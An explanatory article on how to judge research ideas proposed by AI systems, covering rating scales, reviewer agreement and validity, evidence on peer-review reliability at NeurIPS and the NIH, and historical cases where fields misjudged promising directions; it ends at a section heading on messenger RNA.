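# How to judge research ideas proposed by AI systems

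## What is being judged when an AI system proposes a research idea?

A research proposal is a written idea for a study, with a problem, a method and a plan, which people can judge before any result exists. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write more proposals than any group of researchers could. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had an LLM draft 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, but all except about 200 per topic were near-duplicates. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 90,000 proposals from six models.

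Even a modest study takes a person weeks to carry out, so most research ideas proposed by AI systems will never become experiments, and somebody has to choose among them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) notes that AI laboratories report that agents, meaning LLMs that work through many steps with software tools, already support a fast-growing number of their experiments. A research direction may take years to show its worth, so anyone who picks between proposals today has to rely on a quicker judgement. They might judge whether the idea is new, whether it will work, whether experts like it, or whether it will matter later. These are different questions, and a proposal can do well on one and badly on another.

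### The parts of research taste

Researchers call the skill of choosing well "research taste" or "scientific taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into choosing problems worth solving, choosing experiments worth running and drawing the right conclusions from the results. A person can be much better at one of these than another. A doctoral student may design careful experiments on a question that nobody needs answered, while a laboratory head who chooses good questions may read too much into one noisy result. Drawing the right conclusions takes discipline. The strongest human participants in *TasteVal* first measured how much a score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that.

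Most studies measure only one of these abilities, or part of one, and several call that part "taste". In his notes *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, uses the word to mean roughly the choice of good problems. Kanke means judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows their outcomes. Zhong and colleagues mean judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measures impact in citations. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is narrower still and tests whether a model prefers the same proposals for AI safety research (research on preventing harm from AI systems) as experienced researchers do.

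Jaffe and Sherburn measure only part of what they define. They give every participant a fixed problem and score how well they design and interpret experiments. A system could therefore top their benchmark without choosing a problem, while the citation test of Tong and colleagues doesn't require it to design an experiment.

### From proposal to settled opinion

One idea the LLM produced for Si and colleagues is titled "Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing". Its premise is that LLMs state their uncertainty either too coarsely or with false precision. The proposed remedy is to have the model start with a wide confidence interval and then ask it repeatedly whether its knowledge justifies a narrower one.

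At this point the idea exists only as text. A full proposal in that study had a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, worked test cases and a fallback plan in case the method failed. Human experts took 5.5 hours on average to fill in the same template, far longer than an LLM needs.

Reviewers can rate a proposal within days. Two to four NLP researchers scored each proposal, spending about 32 minutes on each review. The ideation score is the rating an idea gets before anyone carries it out. Any conclusion drawn from it about how well the method works is a forecast.

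Testing an idea by carrying it out takes much more work than reviewing the proposal. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers had three months each, worked 103 hours on average and wrote papers of at least four pages. Four or five new reviewers then read each paper and its code, spending 52.5 minutes per review, and gave it an execution score. The ideation–execution gap is the execution score minus the ideation score, so it is negative when an idea scores lower after being carried out. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

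After roughly four months, somebody knows whether the method beat its competitors when one researcher tested it, but not whether anybody else will use it. Formal publication commonly adds some months. Reuse by others shows up only after that, first as a few citations and follow-up papers and then, over several years, as a pattern that one can compare with the record of similar work. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations summed over every future year. Nobody can observe that sum, so in practice they use a finite window. There is no fixed time by which a field broadly agrees on whether a direction was worth taking; agreement can take decades and can later reverse.

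Taste is hard to acquire and to measure because the feedback loop between choosing a direction and learning whether it was a good choice is long. Olah observes that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year.

### What the rating scales measure

Much of the evidence on AI-written ideas comes from reviewers' scores, so the wording of the scales matters. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues used five scales, each from 1 to 10, and described most of the levels in words.

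| Scale | What reviewers judged | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 6 | Meaning of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Difference from existing work, and fresh insight | Many identical ideas exist | Notable differences, probably enough for a new paper | Very different from all earlier ideas, in a clever way |
| Excitement | Likely influence if someone carried it out in full | No contribution that the reviewer can identify | Good enough for a major AI conference, with weaknesses | Would change the field profoundly |
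| Feasibility | Whether a typical doctoral student could do it in one to two months | Impossible, or the experiments make no sense | Doable with reasonable planning | Doable in a few days |
| Expected effectiveness | Chance that the method beats existing ones | Will not work well | Decent chance of moderate gains on a few tests | Sure to win by wide margins on many tests |
| Overall | The idea as a whole | A waste of a student's time | Just above the acceptance threshold of a major conference | Top 5% of published ideas on the topic |

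The levels for excitement and for the overall score refer to acceptance at a conference. A reviewer who gives a 6 is therefore guessing what other reviewers would decide about a paper that does not exist yet, which is different from guessing whether the work will matter. For feasibility, reviewers were to assume plenty of access to commercial models but few graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which AI models run), so even an excellent idea should get a low feasibility score if it needs a large computing cluster.

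The overall score, which is not an average of the other scores, correlated strongly across the reviews with excitement (0.85, where 1 is perfect) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers who read only proposals seem to reward the ideas that interest them and give little weight to whether anyone could carry them out.

For the executed projects, the Stanford team dropped feasibility because the work was already done. Effectiveness now meant observed results instead of predicted ones. The team also added soundness, which is whether the methods and experiments can support the conclusions. In principle, soundness can also be assessed in advance. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLMs can spot an unworkable method before anyone spends money on it. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning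 conference, along with the reviewers' soundness scores.

Scores from different studies do not share a unit. Baig and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means comparable to typical LLM output and 5 means comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher. A 4 on that scale cannot be compared with an 8 in the NLP study.

### Agreement, validity and pairwise accuracy

Suppose that two reviewers, Ana and Ben, are each given four pairs of proposals and choose the one they think is better in each pair. They make the same choice all four times, and both like proposals that build on the method then in fashion. Within five years, progress on that method has stalled, and the proposal they both rejected has turned out to be the better one in every pair.

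Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same work. Validity is how well a judgement matches the outcome it is meant to predict. Agreement is easy to measure because it requires only a second reviewer, but validity can't be measured until the outcome is known.

When two judges pick different proposals from a pair, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a fraction *d* of the pairs, their average accuracy must therefore lie between *d*/2 and 1 − *d*/2. Judges who disagree on 40% of pairs, for example, have an average accuracy between 20% and 80%. Low agreement therefore puts a ceiling on validity, but even perfect agreement isn't evidence of validity, because judges who always agree can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

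This matters especially for an LLM judge, a language model used to score or compare research ideas. Such a judge can be more consistent than a panel of people. Si and colleagues warned in 2024 that this may amount to "trading variance for bias", because the scores vary less but may consistently depend on some irrelevant feature.

Ana and Ben scored zero out of four on pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the same item as the reference verdict. Guessing gives 50% on average, but luck can move the score a good deal when there are few pairs. TASTE has 92 pairs, and someone who flipped a coin for each would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. On 1,000 pairs, they would almost always score between 47% and 53%. A score of 58% would therefore be weak evidence of discernment on 92 pairs but strong evidence on 1,000.

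The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. LLMs often favour an item because of its position, so researchers show each pair in both orders. Baig and colleagues average the two answers, which leaves chance at 50%. Tong and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. Under that rule, a judge that guesses at random separately for each order scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first item scores zero. One small model in their comparison scored 5.3% before training, probably because of position bias or unusable answers. The low score does not show that the model could tell which papers were better and chose the others.

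What pairwise accuracy measures depends just as much on the reference verdict. It measures agreement with experts if the reference is expert preferences, and skill at predicting citations if the reference is citation counts. Neither amounts to full validity unless the reference tracks the worth of the research.

### Why a correct result may not be worth having

In some fields, software can do part of the judging. A proof assistant checks every step of a formally written proof, and a software test runs a piece of code and compares the output with the right answer. Once a proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, though people still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Tong and colleagues point out that AI developers already use such checks as training signals in mathematics and coding, but that the approach is hard to extend to open-ended work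 such as proposing ideas.

A proof assistant accepts a correct proof that some arbitrary forty-digit number is not prime just as it accepts a correct proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have pursued for a century. The two results differ in what other people can do with them, and the proofs contain no information about that.

Kanke's experiment shows the same separation in empirical work. Six AI models read seven recent NLP papers and proposed 415 small experiments, and other AI agents then tried to carry out each one in at most 45 minutes on a single machine. Of the 415, 412 ran to the end and produced a number. Three auditing models judged most of them sound, meaning faithful to the plan and valid. But only 194 were rated sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those were also rated as going beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. These counts need some caution because the ratings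 of value and novelty also came from LLMs. Kanke could check mechanically that a program had finished and written a number, but had to rely on opinions to assess value.

Passing a test can be less informative than it seems, because the outcome can depend on the threshold the agent chose. Four of the agents proposed experiments on whether, during text generation, a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and found one. The fourth predicted at least 8 points and found a smaller difference. The reviewing models judged that all four results supported the hypothesis, so the fourth experiment failed because of its threshold.

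### Four substitutes for the slow verdict

Neither a proof checker nor a finished experiment settles what an idea is worth, so researchers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for its worth. There are four kinds of proxy.

The oldest method is expert opinion. Baig and colleagues used it because AI safety research often concerns the risks of future systems, for which no ground truth exists yet. They had ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, rate 135 proposals. In the first round, the researchers had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Rating a proposal this way is faster than carrying out a three-month project, but slower than an LLM can write one.

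Using a model as the judge removes that bottleneck. In the 2024 study, an LLM compared proposals two at a time over five rounds of a tournament, and the winners went on to the human reviewers. The team chose this LLM because it could tell accepted from rejected ICLR papers 71.4% of the time, so the choice still depended indirectly on expert opinion. Developers can also turn the judge into a reward model, a model that predicts a verdict and supplies the score for training another model. Tong and colleagues trained one model to predict which of two papers had more citations, then used its preferences to train a second model to propose ideas.

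Their citation counts are one substitute that draws on later publications. Zhong and colleagues use later papers differently, by having LLMs write proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025 and comparing those with what researchers published between January and August 2026. A match shows that people went on to do something similar, but a mismatch could mean either that the proposal is poor or that it is a good direction nobody has taken yet. Zhong and colleagues went back to human experts to find out which.

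Quick experiments come closest to a real outcome. In TasteVal, the participant proposes an experiment, an AI coder runs it, and a score that doesn't depend on any reviewer's preference usually comes back within ten minutes of the run's end. The whole attempt may use up to 40 hours of GPU time. This was possible only because Jaffe and Sherburn picked problems with a clean, fast measure of success, and they acknowledge that much frontier research has no such measure. Their benchmark could not include a research direction that would need three years to produce results.

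## How reliable are experts at judging research proposed by people?

Studies of AI-written ideas mostly use expert opinion to judge quality, so it helps to know how reliable that opinion is for work written by people. Most of the evidence comes from peer review. Conferences, journals and funding agencies keep their reviewers' scores, and the research is often old enough to see what became of it. Conference reviewers have the easier task because they read finished papers with results. Grant reviewers judge plans, as anyone choosing among AI proposals must, but they usually know who the applicant is and are familiar with their past work.

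### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two independent committees judge the same submissions. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate groups of reviewers. They re-examined the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, without telling the committees which papers were being reviewed twice. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

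| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if both committees had chosen at random | about 75% | 77% |

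The 23% split rate and the 51% rejection rate describe the same decisions, though the second sounds much worse. If each committee accepts a fraction *a* of the papers and the two disagree on a fraction *d*, then on average *d*/2 of all papers are accepted by the first committee and rejected by the second. Dividing by *a* gives the share of the first committee's acceptances that the second would reject, *d*/(2*a*). For 2021 that is 0.230/(2 × 0.227), or about 0.51. The overall split rate is low because committees reject most papers and agree on most of those rejections. A paper that one committee had rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

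Each committee in 2014 accepted only 43 or 44 papers, so Cortes and Lawrence can only estimate that a second committee would also accept somewhere from 38% to a little over 60% of accepted papers. The 2021 figure is more certain. Some of its splits were close calls. Senior reviewers had marked which recommendations could move up or down a level, and counting those near misses as agreement lowers the split rate to 16%. But the two committees also reached opposite unanimous verdicts on 24 papers.

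The committees agreed less about the top papers. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these, and only three were on both lists. About 89% of one committee's picks were not on the other's list, compared with an expected 97% if both had chosen at random. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that these choices also reflect how widely a paper might appeal, which is more subjective than technical quality. Still, picking the best 3% of a large pile of AI proposals requires the same kind of selection.

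*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates such disagreement without a second committee, by simulating two committees from the reviews that ICLR received between 2017 and 2025. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees for 2021 disagreed on about 23% of papers, the same rate that NeurIPS had observed. This single match is weak evidence that reviewing at NeurIPS isn't unusually noisy.

### What reviewers share

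To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts:

*score* = *f* (paper) + *b* (reviewer) + *e* (this reviewer on this paper)

The first part of a score, *f*, is the opinion of the paper that its reviewers share. The second is how generous the reviewer is, and the third is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 for the three parts. After adjusting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that the other reviewers don't share.

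Cortes and Lawrence call *f* "objective quality", but that term is too strong, because *f* would also include the effect of any fashion that every reviewer follows, like the one that misled Ana and Ben.

The variances imply that two single reviewers' scores should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. A committee's score averages about three reviewers, which cancels some of their private opinion, so the scores of two committees should correlate at about 0.75 if the reviewers are independent. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the 0.50 for single reviewers and find the two consistent. The shortfall from 0.75 could mean that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so that some of what looks like shared judgement is specific to that committee and would change with a different one. An experiment with grant panels, described below, also suggests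 this.

### Do the scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but had struggled to identify good ones.

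Part of that contrast may be a statistical effect called restriction of range. A correlation shrinks when it is computed over only part of a scale, because the items differ less in what is being measured while the noise stays the same. Accepted papers cover only about the top quarter of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts strictly by score, and a single straight-line relation holds throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is two standard errors below that. So restriction of range probably explains some of the difference, and reviewers being worse at telling the best papers apart explains some of the rest, though the assumptions are crude and nearly half of the rejected papers were never found.

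The wording of the question mattered too. Reviewers gave each paper a main score for quality and separately answered yes or no to whether it might have a major impact. The yes-or-no answers correlated with accepted papers' citations at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated with citations more strongly than either measure, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, which would also help it attract citations.

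The evidence from economics is somewhat more favourable to reviewers. *What does peer review know?*, by Matt Clancy, describes how David Card and Stefano DellaVigna tracked papers that economics journals had rejected, which they could do because economists commonly post drafts before publication. Papers with better referee reports were later cited more, even among the rejected papers, so publication in a famous journal can't be the whole explanation.

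### Do grant scores predict results?

The largest test of how well experts judge proposals used grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ranks each application against others on a percentile scale where 0 is best. Two economists examined 137,215 project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, comparing grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar publication records, careers and institutions. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

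In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) analyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

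The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the economists' sample, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of ten percentile points in review score corresponded to a 15% difference in expected citations, or about 43. That is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, and it accounts for well under 1% of the variation, which is about what Fang and colleagues found. A 15% difference in the average can matter a good deal to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it barely helps a person choose between two good proposals.

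Fang and colleagues could not adjust citations for the year of the award, although citation habits and funding thresholds both changed over the period. They think this may have inflated even the small correlation they found. Neither analysis can show how the applications the NIH rejected would have turned out if funded, because a project without money produces less regardless of its merit.

### How far grant reviewers agree

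In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the NIH's procedure and had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications. The reviewers showed no agreement on quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal, and later writers have cited the result as proof that peer review is arbitrary.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that all 25 applications had won funding, either at the first attempt or after revision. This is restriction of range again, now applied to agreement. Reliability, in the sense they use, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. Write *T* for the variance between proposals and *S* for the variance between reviewers of the same proposal. With *n* reviewers,

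*reliability* = *T* / (*T* + *S*/*n*)

Keeping only the best proposals shrinks *T* but leaves *S* much the same, so the ratio falls towards zero even though the reviewers are just as competent. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three, which they call good. When they kept only the top 70% or so, the estimate dropped to roughly zero. With two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual estimation method can also give exactly zero when the true reliability is slightly higher.

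Their demonstration slightly overstates the effect of restriction of range, because they selected the top proposals by the same scores whose reliability they then calculated, which by itself pushes the averages closer together. Restriction of range also can't explain every poor result. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded. Three reviewers together still reached a reliability of only 0.2, and it would have taken twelve to reach 0.5. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for these European Union research grants. Agreement seems to depend heavily on the funder, the pool of applications and the procedure.

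Reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones, as the objection implies, but an agency that funds one application in ten has to choose among the best, where scores are least reliable. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time when the application was among the best. Studies that filter AI-generated proposals before people read them probably have the same problem.

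In one study, discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel but not between panels. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, ran four mock panels with 42 experienced NIH reviewers in all, who worked from a common pool of 25 cancer-research applications. Carnes and Pier (2017) give the results as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so one panel's consensus was almost no help in predicting what another would decide.

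One possible reason, seen in video recordings, is that panel members spent part of the meeting agreeing on what a given score should mean, such as how serious a weakness an "outstanding" application may have. The NIH leaves such words vague on purpose, so each panel worked out its own meaning. If researchers let a group of experts discuss AI proposals and then report how well the group agrees, the figure will tend to overstate the experts' reliability.

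### Novelty, expertise and the papers that got away

Greater expertise has mixed effects on how reviewers judge proposals. In the comparison of reviewer pairs above, it did not raise agreement on which applications deserved funding. In a randomised experiment on medical research proposals, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialism, perhaps because they knew more about what could go wrong. They also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. An AI system's idea could therefore score lower because it is new or because the reviewer specialises in the subject.

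Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined factors including reviewers' experience and expertise, how similar the reviewers were to each other, and how thorough the procedure was. Several factors had statistically detectable effects, but most of the effects were small. No single feature of the reviewers appears to explain most of the disagreement.

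A penalty for novelty would matter most for the rare papers that become very influential. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. The editors and reviewers generally chose well, and papers with more favorable reviews tended to get more citations. But the journals rejected 14 of the most highly cited manuscripts, and editors rejected 12 of those without sending them for review.

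The journals rejected 94% of what they received, so about 13 of any 14 manuscripts picked at random would be rejects. The editors also turned away well over two thirds of all submissions without review, so rejecting 12 of these 14 that way is not far from their ordinary rate. The rejections therefore need not mean that gatekeepers fear unconventional work, though people often read them that way. They do suggest that the journals had no visible skill at recognising the few papers that would matter most, although 14 papers are too few to rule out a modest skill. Some of the papers may also simply have suited a specialist journal better.

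### More reviewers, forecasts and lotteries

The simplest way to make reviews more reliable is to ask more people. Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for a single NIH reviewer. By their formula, the average score of six reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.76, and that of twelve about 0.86. Each added reviewer helps less, and these gains hold only if the reviewers judge independently. Averaging also doesn't remove a prejudice that all the reviewers share. It would make that prejudice more decisive, because fewer of the proposals they are prejudiced against would get through by luck.

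A second remedy is to ask experts for predictions that can be checked soon, such as the result of a particular experiment. Economists have asked specialists to predict the outcomes of behavioural experiments, and psychologists have set up betting markets on whether published findings will replicate. About a week before the results of the 2014 NeurIPS experiment came out, Cortes and Lawrence helped to put a question on a forecasting site about what share of papers would get split decisions. The median answer was around 30%. Cortes predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the actual figure was 25.9%.

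People forecast poorly when they have a stake in the outcome. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that before the 2021 decisions, authors gave their own papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed on which was better about a third of the time, despite knowing the work closely. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, so one can give more weight to people with a good record. But even a correct forecast doesn't show whether the result is worth having.

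Fang and Casadevall argue in *Research Funding* for a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and a random draw decides among the rest. This fits the evidence fairly well, since reviewers are better at recognising poor work than at ranking good work. New Zealand's Health Research Council already picks some of its grants by lottery.

The figures from Fang and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much a lottery would reduce a stronger project's chance of funding. Suppose that an agency can fund half of the applications in the top fifth. A project that will end up in the more-cited half has a 58% chance of funding if the agency goes by the scores, and a 50% chance in a lottery. But a lottery saves much of the time that reviewers spend on fine distinctions, and it stops one committee's taste from excluding the same kind of work year after year. Similarly, Cortes and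 Lawrence would rather have conferences make inconsistent errors than repeat the same error every time.

A pure draw within the top fifth may still discard useful information. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned more citations than the rest, and the economists found the relation between score and outcome steepest among the very best scores. An agency could fund the few proposals with the very best scores outright and draw lots among the others. Because the draw would fund some projects with middling scores, the agency could compare their results with those of better-scored projects some years later to see how well the scores had predicted them.

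## How have scientific fields misjudged promising directions?

Whole fields can be wrong for decades, as they were about continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers. People who defend an unusual idea often point out that experts once laughed at these theories. But the popular versions of these stories usually leave out what the critics knew at the time, and some of their objections were good.

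### Continental drift

The American geologist Frank Taylor proposed in 1910 that the continents had moved sideways over great distances, and the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener followed with a book in 1915 (O'Hara 2018, *A Brief History of Geology*). Wegener pointed to matching rocks, fossils and coastlines on opposite sides of the Atlantic.

Critics of continental drift had other explanations. According to the encyclopedia entry *Historic Dispute*, American geologists mostly held that continents and oceans had always been roughly where they are now, a view that fit the Appalachians, the mountains they knew best. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess thought that continents could sink and become sea floor, which would explain how related animals came to live on both sides of an ocean. Accepting drift meant giving up much of this. Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) reports that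 in 1928 Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago quoted a colleague who complained that geologists would have to forget seventy years of learning and start again.

Textbooks usually say that geologists rejected continental drift because nobody knew of a force that could move a continent, but the historian Naomi Oreskes doubts that this objection decided the matter. It was a fair objection to Wegener's own explanation, since the forces he suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, argues that the field badly needed a new theory. The discovery of radioactive heat had undermined the old idea that mountains form as the Earth cools and shrinks. The idea of sunken land bridges conflicted with isostasy, the principle that light continental rock floats on denser rock below. In 1926 the geologist Chester Longwell wrote that drift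 promised to solve some "troublesome enigmas". By 1968 he was complaining that its supporters had mostly argued for it for the wrong reasons and could not picture a mechanism.

*The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) attributes American geologists' rejection of drift to their own ideas about how to do geology. *The shifting fortunes of drift*, in Times Higher Education, summarises her view: accepting drift would have meant abandoning their deepest beliefs and methods. European geologists were more receptive, although they had no better mechanism for drift, which is hard to reconcile with the textbook account that it was rejected for lack of one. Historians also dispute the importance of a 1926 New York symposium that supposedly turned Americans against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that Americans had discussed drift widely before then, and that the symposium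 papers were too weak to justify rejecting it.

Magnetic evidence changed most geologists' minds. In the 1950s, measurements of old rocks suggested that the continents had shifted relative to the poles. In 1963 researchers explained the stripes of alternating magnetism on either side of mid-ocean ridges as the result of new sea floor spreading outwards. By the late 1960s most geologists accepted that continents move, about fifty years after Wegener's book. A geologist in 1926 had none of this evidence and could reasonably withhold belief, but it was much less reasonable to call the idea unscientific, as some Americans did.

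### Neural networks and the approach that beat them

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published an early version, the perceptron, in 1957. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that such networks have strict limits. For example, a network with only one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on.

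The proofs were correct. Adding layers removes that limit, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the extra layers. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) treats this as the field's main bottleneck. Computing power was another obstacle. A reader commenting on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that the hardware needed to run useful networks would have been unaffordable, so even if the field had changed its mind earlier, success might not have come much sooner.

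Olazaran disputes the popular account, which he calls the official history, that Minsky and Papert showed neural networks were a dead end and everyone sensibly moved on. He argues that researchers could reasonably have drawn different conclusions from Minsky and Papert's proofs, and that the pessimistic reading prevailed because it helped to establish symbolic AI, a rival approach that was then building its own institutions and funding.

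Opinion of neural networks changed in two stages. In 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, a method that traces an error in the output back through the layers to work out how each connection should change. Interest revived, but many AI researchers remained unconvinced. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how the symbolic camp had long mocked neural networks, which then produced spectacular results in image recognition and translation from about 2010. This was more than fifty years after the first perceptron.

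Symbolic AI was overvalued. Its supporters wrote down facts and rules and had programs reason from them. Early results were impressive, but according to EPFL, the Swiss technical university, the research "petered out" and contributed to the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when the promised progress failed to arrive. Japan's government backed a similar approach in 1982 with its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers for programs based on logic. The engineers built working machines, but hardly anyone bought them, partly because ordinary computers improved so fast.

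Symbolic methods still have important uses, including in the proof assistants that check mathematics. But expecting them to lead to general intelligence was a mistake, and it worsened the field's misjudgment of neural networks because the two approaches competed for the same money and students. Any laboratory choosing among proposals runs the same risk, since accepting a weak proposal uses up resources that a better one needed.

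### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach. He and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, later examined 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had an ulcer of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach. By 1983 Marshall was convinced that it caused ulcers.

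*Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reconstructs why most specialists thought it absurd that bacteria could cause ulcers. They believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive long, so the samples might be contaminated. They also had evidence for the accepted theory that excess acid caused ulcers, since people with more stomach acid got more ulcers and drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers. Marshall had shown only a correlation, and most people who carry the bacterium never develop an ulcer. But the acid theory had a well-known weakness, since ulcers often came back after treatment.

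In the best-known episode, described in the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in July 1984. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, which cleared up by itself, but he never got an ulcer. The experiment therefore supported only the claim that the bacterium causes gastritis, although people often tell it as the moment when he proved his case.

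Clinical trials did far more to persuade other researchers. Marshall and his colleagues treated 100 ulcer patients with an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who were still infected and 21% of those who were not. Critics replied that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, and that patients could guess their treatment because bismuth darkens stools. An Austrian team addressed the first objection in 1993 by leaving out the bismuth. Ulcers recurred in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. In February 1994, an NIH panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

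Accounts differ on how slowly medicine accepted the bacterial explanation of ulcers. Tanenbaum (2005) writes in *Delayed Gratification* that "decades passed" before most doctors prescribed antibiotics. Thagard describes a faster change among researchers. Bacteriologists soon accepted that the bacterium lived in the stomach, and specialist opinion on ulcers changed within about eleven years, though practising doctors lagged behind. Marshall had feared that he would have to wait for a new generation of gastroenterologists, but this was too pessimistic. Martin Blaser, who thought him a madman in 1983, became a leading researcher on the bacterium. Eleven years is not especially slow, given that each trial had to follow patients for a year or more.

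The reason medicine dropped an earlier bacterial theory of ulcers is also disputed. It is usually attributed to a large 1950s study in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched the literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had abandoned the theory before he published (*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, 2021).

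### Messenger RNA as a medicine

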